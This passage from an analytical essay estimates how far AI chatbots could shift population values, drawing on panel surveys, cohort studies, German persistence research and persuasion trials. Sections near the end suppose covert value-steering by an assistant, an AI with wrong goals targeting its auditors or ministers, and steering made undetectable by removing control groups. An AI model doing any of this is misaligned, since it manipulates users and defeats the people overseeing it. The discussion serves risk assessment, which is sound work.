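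Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions and scales. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of them. On most of the others, less than 1% of the sample showed lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%. Changes in behaviour such as churchgoing and party membership were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes. New churchgoers make friends who expect to see them the next week, but a new opinion about the courts has no similar support.

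Of the 108 items with some lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger adults changed more on 14 of these, and older people changed more on the other eight. One of the 14 was whether other people can be trusted, on which there was no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30.

This fits the rapid fading of campaign messages, which may move a voter's answers for a few days without moving the settled level.

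The method misses changes that everyone shares, which matters for mass persuasion. If every American had become slightly more respectful of authority, their relative positions would have stayed the same and the calculation would have shown no change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly address this with models that let the average change. They analysed each group of interviewees separately, giving 536 sets of answers. The settled account fitted better in 71% of the sets, lasting revision fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Even a model with a fixed average fitted acceptably in 83%.

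Other researchers put more emphasis on change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) finds strong evidence that people change in lasting ways during adulthood, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and similarly found that lasting change was common but usually small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates.

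All these studies measure change in ordinary life. They show that adults' opinions seldom drift far by themselves over a few years. None of them tested how adults would respond to a strong, one-sided effort lasting decades.

### When younger people replace older ones

A society can change a great deal even if no adult changes their mind, because people die and others grow up with different views. In *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, Davis (2010) analysed 178 questions from the General Social Survey and concluded that this process, cohort replacement, was by far the strongest driver of change.

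Changing a population's values by changing each new cohort is slow. Suppose everyone becomes an adult at 18 and dies at 78, and all cohorts are the same size. If a new curriculum shifts each new cohort by 0.2 SD and doesn't affect older people, the average among adults would shift by 0.1 SD after thirty years and by the full 0.2 SD after sixty.

Cohort replacement seems to matter most for opinions on subjects that people find hard to discuss. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They suggest two reasons: such opinions may be central to how people see the world, and people who avoid a subject don't find out when their neighbours' views have changed. If the second reason is right, the perceived norm can lag behind private opinion for years.

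Attitudes to homosexuality are the main exception, and changed more consistently across the eight countries than anything else in that study. In the United States, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, with almost all of the increase after 1990. That is a shift of about 1.4 SD on the bell-curve conversion used earlier. The only comparable change in the table is the loss of religion in East Germany.

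Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, divided the rise into two parts. Growing acceptance within cohorts accounted for about 58% of it, and cohort replacement for 37%. (The method is approximate, so the parts don't add up to exactly 100%.) The balance changed over time:

| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Change from cohort replacement (points) |
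|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Before 1991, opinion looked static because the two processes almost cancelled out. After that, they moved opinion in the same direction, and change within cohorts contributed more.

Kiley and Vaisey's interviews confirm that individuals changed their minds about gay rights, since answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting revision. A large shift among adults is therefore possible, but nobody produced this one by controlling what people heard. Kranjac and Wagmiller list several likely causes, including more openly gay friends, relatives and television characters, new marriage laws, and a public debate that moved from religion to civil rights, but they did not test these separately. The civil rights debate, like the doorstep conversations, appealed to a value many people already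 held, so even this change may have been partly in attitudes rather than values.

The rise in support for same-sex marriage may also be less permanent than it looked. Support grew from 27% in 1996 (Fortune, 2026) to a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023. Gallup found that by May 2026 it had fallen back to 65%, and that the share of people who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable was at its lowest since 2016. The decline is mostly among Republicans, only 37% of whom now support same-sex marriage.

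A much larger dataset supports the same conclusion. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* reports that implicit anti-gay bias, which researchers measure through quick, automatic responses, fell by 64% between 2007 and 2020. In data from 2.5 million Americans between 2021 and 2024, both implicit and openly stated bias rose. The increases were larger among younger people, who had changed most in the earlier period. If that continues, the replacement of older generations by younger ones will no longer push opinion in one direction.

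### What children take from their parents

For a change to outlast the people who first experienced it, the next generation has to acquire it. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier proposed a simple model of how this happens. Suppose people either have a trait, such as strict obedience to authority, or don't, and that a share q of the population has it. A child adopts the parent's version with probability d. Otherwise the child copies someone chosen at random from the whole population. A child whose parent has the trait therefore acquires it with probability

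d + (1 − d)q

and a child whose parent lacks it acquires it with probability (1 − d)q.

If 30% of people have the trait and d is 0.4, a child whose parents have the trait has a 58% chance of having it (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), and a child whose parents lack it has an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3). The gap between the two groups is 40 points, which equals d. The overall share stays at 30%, because 0.3 × 58% + 0.7 × 18% = 30%. As long as both kinds of parents are equally successful at passing on their own version, differences between families shrink with each generation while the share of the population with the trait stays the same.

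The share changes only if one kind of parent is more successful at passing on their trait. If parents with the trait have a d of 0.6 and the others have 0.4, the share rises from 30% to 34% in one generation. Bisin and Verdier expect parents in a minority to try harder, because their children are unlikely to pick up the trait elsewhere. This helps explain how small religious and ethnic groups survive, and Fouka uses similar reasoning about German families after the language ban.

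For a rougher calculation, suppose that a campaign shifts one group of parents by 0.2 SD and that each generation inherits half of its parents' shift. The children would keep 0.1 SD and the grandchildren 0.05 SD. The one-half rate is assumed rather than measured, and it suits a group living among people the campaign did not reach. If the campaign had shifted everyone, children would also meet the new view at school and among friends, and in Bisin and Verdier's model the whole 0.2 SD could then survive.

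Evidence on how much children inherit is thin. De Vera, Garcia-Brazales and Lin (2026), in *Educating for Growth, Breeding Skepticism*, studied a 1986 Chinese law that raised compulsory schooling to nine years. Provinces adopted it at different times, and it applied only to people aged 15 or younger. The law lengthened schooling but didn't change what schools taught. Each extra year made people less tolerant of inequality and more worried about corruption, by about 0.06 standard deviations.

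The researchers then looked at 1,443 children of people who had been near the age limit. The children had answered questions about whether hard work and intelligence pay off, whether economic growth requires a wider income gap, and whether they trusted officials. Children whose mothers had been young enough for the law to apply agreed less with the government's views, by 0.115 SD, a borderline result. A father's exposure made no clear difference. When the analysis included both parents, the effect of the mother's exposure rose to 0.15 SD, but the standard errors reported for that estimate don't match its stated significance.

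De Vera and colleagues call these results suggestive, which seems right. The estimated effect on the children is more than twice the effect of exposure to the law on the parents' overall score. This would be strange if the children had only inherited their mothers' views, although the questions were not identical. Exposed mothers may also have had better jobs and different neighbours, and their children could have learned from those surroundings. Exposed mothers were also born later, so they tended to be younger than other mothers of children the same age, and the analysis does not adjust for this.

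German surveys suggest that Nazi teaching had much less effect, if any, on the next generation. About 7% of Germans born between 1915 and 1944 were committed antisemites, almost double the share among those born later. Many in the later group were children of people who had grown up under the regime. They clearly did not fully inherit their parents' views, though they might have been even less antisemitic if their parents had gone to different schools.

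### Six centuries in German towns

Some evidence suggests that local hostility to Jews lasted far longer. In a study of over 300 German towns, Voigtländer and Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more likely in towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. Residents of these towns also gave the Nazis more votes and sent more letters to *Der Stürmer*, and more of the towns' Jews were deported. By the sixteenth century most larger German cities no longer had a Jewish community, so in many places the hostility must have survived for generations with no Jews living there.

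Families alone could hardly have preserved the difference for this long. Nearly 600 years is about 23 generations. If each generation kept half of the difference it inherited, less than a millionth would be left by the 1930s. Even if each kept 90%, only about 9% would remain. A whole community has to pass on a difference for it to last this long, so that children who don't copy their parents copy neighbours with the same view.

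Voigtländer and Voth's surveys from 1996 and 2006 give some support to this idea. People in the third of towns that had voted most for antisemitic parties and the Nazis between 1890 and 1933 were 0.17 SD more antisemitic than people in the third that had voted least for them. The link was about as strong for people born after 1950 as for those born around 1910, so it does not depend on personal memories of the period.

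The link with old voting patterns was strongest among people who said that their family or friends agreed about foreigners, and weak or absent where there was no such agreement. Immigrants' children also tended to share the local level of hostility to foreigners, though first-generation immigrants did not. These children can't have got it from German grandparents, so they probably got it from schools and friends. The link with old voting patterns was weaker where many refugees had settled after the war, as we would expect if it depended on neighbours who shared a history.

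Critics raise the serious objection that the results of such studies look far more certain than they are when statistical methods treat neighboring towns as separate cases. Towns close to each other tend to be alike in religion, wealth, farming and much else, including how they vote. If one Bavarian town was hostile to Jews in both 1900 and 2000, the next town probably was too, so it adds little independent evidence.

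In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly replaced the historical variables in published studies of long-run persistence with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. The random numbers often explained the modern outcomes at least as well as the historical variables did.

Voigtländer and Voth's survey analysis is open to this objection because it allows for similar answers among people in the same town, but not for similarities between neighbouring towns. The same concern applies to the American counties where *The Birth of a Nation* was screened, because the counties with hate groups today may be close together for reasons unrelated to the film.

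Kelly's criticism shows that the evidence for persistence is weaker than the published significance tests suggest, not that nothing persisted. It applies less strongly to the German case, because very antisemitic areas often lie right beside areas with little antisemitism. A random map also would not explain why the link is stronger in families that agree with one another, or weaker where refugees arrived, though those comparisons use smaller samples and are less precise. The evidence for persistence over the last century is therefore reasonably good. The link to the fourteenth century is much less secure, because any lasting feature of a town, such as its position on a trade route, could have influenced both the medieval pogroms and the modern votes.

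## Estimating how far an AI could shift values by communication alone

No trial has exposed people to a persuasive AI over a period of years, so any long-run estimate has to extrapolate from shorter trials. The simplest approach assumes that each conversation shifts a person's values by some amount, and that part of the shift from earlier conversations fades. The total shift levels off when each new conversation adds only as much as has faded since the last one.

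### The basic calculation

Three numbers are enough for a first estimate:

- r is the share of people who have a persuasive conversation in each period.
- d is the average shift from one conversation.
- k is the share of existing change that remains one period later.

Suppose the average shift is S after the latest round of conversations. By the next round only k × S remains, and the new conversations add r × d. The shift stops growing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

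S = r × d/(1 − k)

Velez and colleagues' overt conversation about basic income gives d = 0.36 SD, and their social media test gives k = 0.6 for three weeks.

| People who talk with the AI every three weeks | Average shift at the limit | Change on an evenly split question | Shift left 18 weeks after the conversations stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 SD | 4 points | Under 0.01 SD |
| 30% | 0.27 SD | 11 points | 0.01 SD |
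| 100% | 0.9 SD | 32 points | 0.04 SD |

The shift reaches 95% of its limit after six rounds, or 18 weeks. In this model, thirty years of persuasion therefore change values hardly more than four months do, and once the persuasion stops, the shift disappears about as quickly as it built up.

The table gives the shift just after a round of conversations. If people had their conversations at different times, spread evenly over the three weeks, the average shift at any moment would be about 0.7 SD rather than 0.9, because most people would have lost some of the effect since their last conversation.

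The calculation assumes that d and k apply to the same subject, although they come from different ones. It also assumes that effects add up, that nobody argues back, and that a shift in an attitude can stand in for a shift in a value. All of these assumptions are doubtful, and some matter much more than others.

### How many people would have the conversation?

The trial's records give a rough idea of r. Participants had about 24 conversations every three weeks, and the researchers counted how many touched on various subjects. The table shows what would happen if the chatbot turned every conversation on a subject into a full argument as effective as the one about basic income.

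| Subject | Conversations per person in three weeks | Average shift at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.01 | 0.01 SD |
| Immigration | 0.07 | 0.07 SD |
| The 2026 midterm elections | 0.17 | 0.15 SD |
| Economic problems | 0.44 | 0.39 SD |
| Everyday money and work | 1.1 | 0.99 SD |

For a typical political subject, then, r = 10% is already generous. The trial's payments also made its participants unusually active users.

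A chatbot that argued at every opportunity would probably lose some of its audience. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert trial and generated a second reply to each under the overt instruction. They scored both replies with an AI model trained to predict which answers users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher, and the gap was 0.76 SD where the overt reply had brought up basic income. These scores are only a proxy for what users would do, but they suggest that raising d tends to lower r.

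Values could come up in conversation far more often than any policy. Suppose respect for authority is relevant to a quarter of a user's conversations, or six every three weeks, and the chatbot adds a covert comment to each. The average effect per persuasive conversation in the covert trial was a little under 0.03 SD. At that rate, the total shift would level off at about 0.4 SD, as large as the gap between East and West Germans' views of the state in 1997. This estimate is very weakly supported, because the covert effect could be zero and nobody has shown that such comments add up. But a small effect per conversation isn't enough to rule out a large total.

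### Other values of d and k

The overt conversation worked much better in one direction than the other. It moved supporters of basic income 0.42 SD against the policy, but moved opponents only 0.22 SD towards it. Other experiments give a wider range:

| Conversation | d | Limit if 10% take part | Limit if everyone takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the covert argument about basic income | 0.07 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.17 SD |
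| Overt argument for basic income, with opponents | 0.22 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Overt argument about basic income, average | 0.36 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.9 SD |
| AI arguing against conspiracy theories, nine trials | 0.45 SD | 0.11 SD | 1.1 SD |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on basic income, separate test | 0.82 SD | 0.20 SD | 2.0 SD |

The conspiracy figure is an average that Velez and colleagues cite from a continuing review of AI trials.

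Retention is even less certain. In the social media test, the effect fell by 0.07 SD over the first three weeks, with a standard error of 0.04. The data therefore fit anything from almost no loss to a loss of more than four fifths. If everyone takes part and d is 0.36 SD, the limit is 0.6 SD at k = 0.4, 0.9 SD at k = 0.6 and 3.6 SD at k = 0.9. When k is 1, nothing fades and there is no limit.

Two experiments on outcomes closer to values suggest that d or k could be higher. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, the estimated increase in humility was no smaller after two weeks, though the estimate is uncertain enough that half of the increase could have faded.

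In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, people discussed 20 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, with a chatbot that favoured either moral rules or good consequences. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in their attachment to rules and 0.98 SD in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. If everyone repeated the exercise every three weeks, the formula would give limits of about 1.6 and 2.7 SD for these gaps.

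The larger figure would put the average person beyond 99% of the original population, which is hard to believe. The participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas at the follow-up, so some may have remembered their answers rather than changed their principles. In a second experiment, the chatbots' influence extended to opinions on social policy, which is better evidence of a general change.

### If part of every shift lasts

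A single value of k cannot describe how the effect fades over a longer period. With k = 0.6, less than 0.1% of an effect would remain after ten months. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a median of ten months after their conversations on UK policies, 14% of the effect remained, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 26%. Part of the effect seems to fade quickly, while the rest fades slowly or not at all.

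This changes the long-run estimate more than anything else. The next table assumes that 10% of people have a conversation every three weeks for thirty years. Most of each shift fades as before, but enough of it fades more slowly that 14% remains after ten months.

| How quickly the slower part fades | Average shift after thirty years | Change on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| No slower part | 0.09 SD | 4 points |
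| Half every year | 0.30 SD | 12 points |
| Half every 2 years | 0.41 SD | 16 points |
| Half every 5 years | 0.78 SD | 28 points |
| Half every 10 years | 1.25 SD | 39 points |
| Never | 2.7 SD | 50 points |

After one year, every row except the first would show a shift of about 0.17 or 0.18 SD, so researchers could not tell those rows apart even with a year-long trial. They would have to stop the conversations and measure people again years later.

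The bottom rows are calculations, not forecasts. If everyone took part and nothing in the slower part faded, the shift after thirty years would be a meaningless 27 SD or so. Effects must stop adding up at some point, because a person who already agrees can't move much further and a twentieth conversation repeats much of the first. Population turnover also reduces the total. After thirty years, about half of adults would have grown up since the campaign began, and if the campaign reached only adults, the last row would fall from 2.7 to about 2 SD.

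If even a small part of each shift is permanent, the long-run result depends mainly on the level at which these changes stop accumulating, which no experiment has measured. *Talk2AI*, which covers more than 30,000 turns of conversation over four weekly sessions, can show whether a fourth conversation adds as much as the first, but not how much a hundredth would add.

### Opposition, backlash and the step from attitudes to values

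If a rival AI has the same reach and skill, the simplest assumption is that the two effects cancel and the average shift is zero. A rival with half the reach would halve the shift. Human opponents would also reduce it. In the UK experiments, elite debaters had about two thirds of the AI's effect. If a debater answered every AI conversation and the effects subtracted, the 0.9 SD shift would shrink to about 0.3 SD.

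Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning before people talked with an AI that was trying to change their minds, and concluded that it gives some protection. But Costello and colleagues found no clear benefit from telling people that the AI would argue against their conspiracy theory. The disclosure reduced the AI's 11-point effect by about 2 points, but the true change could have been anywhere from a 6-point reduction to a 2-point increase. Any trust people build up in an assistant they use every day would also work against a warning.

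For some people d may be negative. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people discuss American defence spending with a chatbot. Every version of the chatbot used the same accurate facts, but some framed them in terms of pacifism and others in terms of saving public money. Framings that clashed with a participant's values consistently backfired. The study was exploratory and covered only one issue, so it does not overturn the evidence that arguments seldom backfire. However, most of that evidence concerned facts and policies rather than values. If a fifth of people moved 0.36 SD away from the intended value and the rest moved 0.36 SD towards it, the limit would fall from 0.9 to 0.54 SD.

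Treating attitudes as values probably also inflates the estimate, since a person's view of one policy can change without the value behind it changing. If a fifth of each attitude shift carried over to the underlying value, the 0.9 SD would become 0.18 SD. The fifth is a guess, because there is no good measurement of this fraction. For values that people seldom hear questioned, treating attitudes as values could even make the estimate too low.

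### Why history sets no ceiling

The strongest historical cases produced lasting shifts of between 0.1 and 0.5 SD in political and national attitudes, and a larger shift in East German religion. These may not be the most that any persuader could achieve, although a chatbot might be expected to do less than a state that moved people by 0.4 SD with schools, radio and police.

That reasoning is incomplete, but it is sound because coercion and institutions helped produce those shifts, and an AI relying on communication alone would have neither.

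But the historical persuaders also lacked things an AI has. A textbook cannot answer a pupil's objection, and the Nazi radio service could not find out which sentences put listeners off. An AI can reply to each doubt, compare thousands of versions of an argument and be available at any hour. A child could start talking with one before learning to read. None of the historical cases tested that combination.

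The historical and AI effects also differ in how long they last. The gap between East and West Germans was still about half its 1997 size twenty years later, while the 0.9 SD effect from the basic calculation would almost vanish in 18 weeks. A brief AI effect can therefore be larger than any in the historical record without being a greater change in what people value.

### The case for expecting less

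The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than popular accounts of propaganda suggest. They check a message against what they already believe, judge the reasons for it and consider whether its source is competent and means well. When they have no time to check, they tend to keep their existing view rather than accept the message. On this account, propaganda succeeds mostly when it tells people what they were already inclined to think, and the results on Nazi radio and election campaigns largely fit that account.

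Another sceptical argument is that demand, rather than supply, limits the influence of propaganda. People have limited attention and choose their sources, so a new source of false or slanted content has to win its audience from established ones, which have good reason to expose its mistakes. The people who want conspiracy theories can already find plenty, so cheaper production would add little. Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of this argument, pointing out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

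Both arguments are strongest when the persuader is a stranger with an obvious agenda. They are less reassuring about an assistant that people already use for tax forms and recipes, because it has already proved useful and already has an audience. People also seem poor at checking the content, since participants in the UK experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

### The case for expecting much more

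The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "hypersuasion" for influence that is cheap, tireless, always available and accurately tailored to each person. The professional canvassers in the UK experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. An AI company could compare millions of conversations and find strategies that no person would discover. For example, a system might learn that a certain kind of user rejects an argument at first but accepts a milder version ten days later, after a conversation about something else. The experiments so far have not tested strategies like this.

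Many people might also choose to be persuaded. A church, party or movement could offer its members an assistant that strengthens their faith in the cause and prepares them to answer critics. For these people r would be close to 100%, and nobody would need to hide anything. Communities could become harder to argue with even if no one switched sides. There is little direct evidence for this, and GPT-4 failed in the experiment that tried to strengthen people's existing political views.

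*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and adds that technical problems in training may leave it an unreliable source of truth. The prediction about persuasion is already partly true in typed conversation, but people disagree about how much further AI's advantage can grow.

One reason for doubt is that humans have been trying to persuade one another, and to resist persuasion, for as long as they have had language, so there may be less room for improvement here than in mathematics. The UK experiments offer some support for this, since persuaders within the same group differed very little in skill (a standard deviation of about 0.7 points), even though the groups included champions of a large tournament and elite debaters. If brilliant technique could double the effect of a 15-minute typed conversation,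 we might expect someone to have found it. But people may be unable to try enough strategies, and short exchanges with strangers don't test the effects of friendship, loyalty or time.

Slow feedback is another obstacle. An AI optimizer can learn within minutes which reply changes a survey answer, but it has to wait ten years to learn what changes a value for that long. It could use early signs that predict lasting change, but somebody would first have to discover reliable ones.

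Even a large gain in skill might matter less than a gain in reach. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions has an effect of 15.9 points, 1.7 times their average. In the basic calculation, that increase would raise the limit from 0.09 to 0.15 SD if 10% of people take part. If everyone took part, the limit would rise to 0.9 SD with no improvement in skill.

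### Small groups and powerful people

A small average shift can come from large changes in a few people. If the 10% who talk with the AI are the same people every time, each of them would move by 0.9 SD and everyone else would not move at all. The population average would still be 0.09 SD.

Rarer effects would be almost impossible to detect in an average. If one user in a thousand were exceptionally susceptible and moved by 3 SD, the average would rise by 0.003 SD. The final survey in the covert trial covered 2,566 people, so it would have included two or three such users, while a billion users would include a million. Teng and colleagues mention reports of an adolescent's suicide involving a personalized chatbot, and warnings about AI toys that hold emotionally manipulative conversations with children. We can't tell from such reports how common serious harm is or what caused it, nor can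 we rule it out with a trial designed to measure an average.

A small group could also matter because of who is in it. An AI that wanted a country to value obedience might do better to persuade the education minister than ten million voters. Persuading the minister would involve only communication, but the minister could then change the curriculum, which would go well beyond communication. Heads of AI companies and the staff who test new models are other possible targets. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system with the wrong goals could try to influence the people responsible for auditing it.

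Leaders are not easy to influence, though, because they tend to hold firm political opinions, hear from many advisers and face rivals who would gain by exposing a strange change of direction. Their institutions can also refuse to follow them. Still, charismatic advisers and founders of movements have influenced leaders in the past, so it is possible. The average effect on survey participants is almost no guide to how often such influence would succeed, because the outcome depends on the particular leader and the opportunity rather than on a typical voter.

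### Control of the channel

Some researchers worry most about who decides what persuasive systems will argue for. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) thinks some fears about persuasive AI are exaggerated and describes AI and humans as roughly equally persuasive in many settings. Newer experiments have found that AI is clearly more persuasive. McKenna's main worry, which applies in either case, is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of reasons that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions.

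Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the companies that supply the models. Even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the best model and their messages cancelled out, the company that built it could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

Influence by omission does not fit the formula well, because d measures the effect of an argument that people hear. If a company never let its assistant make the case for civil disobedience, it might not change anyone's mind in any single conversation. Over many years, though, users could find that arguments for obedience came to mind more easily than arguments for disobedience. Regular Fox viewers changed some opinions when CNN showed them news that Fox had left out, so omission can affect opinions, but its effect on values over decades is unknown.

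Cheap persuasive AI could also weaken those who now dominate public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a small charity could use it to argue its case as well as any large organization. That requires several capable systems with different owners, or at least one system that will argue for anybody.

### What would break the estimate

The adult trials would be a poor guide to how AI tutors and companions affect children. Both d and k come from registered voters, who already had decades of other influences. Early conversations with an AI might change a child's values more, or for longer, and the change would spread through the population as each cohort grew up. A tutor that a school requires is a form of institutional control, whereas a companion that a child chooses to talk to is communication alone. The companion's effects may be harder to study, since parents and teachers would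 not see most of what it told the child.

A single dominant assistant would remove most of the opposition. Teng and colleagues cite estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for the Chinese chatbot Doubao, but these users can still switch to a competitor or ask a second chatbot to check the first. If almost everyone used the same assistant for news, schoolwork and advice, r could approach 100% for any subject it raised, and fewer people would have an independent source to check its answers against. They might not develop much judgement of their own, either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognizing it.

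Covert steering would also become harder to detect by comparing groups. The trial could detect a shift of 0.03 SD because its control group used an ordinary chatbot. If one assistant gradually shifted a whole country's values, there would be no control group, and pollsters would see only a trend with many possible causes.

The formula does not count value change that comes from AI advice to institutions. A ministry that used an AI to draft its welfare rules, or a hospital that used one to decide who gets a scarce treatment, could adopt the system's priorities without the AI persuading any member of the public. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* gives healthcare and self-driving cars as examples of where a system's moral principles could affect such decisions. Many people living under the resulting rules might come to see them as normal, much as East Germans did with state welfare.
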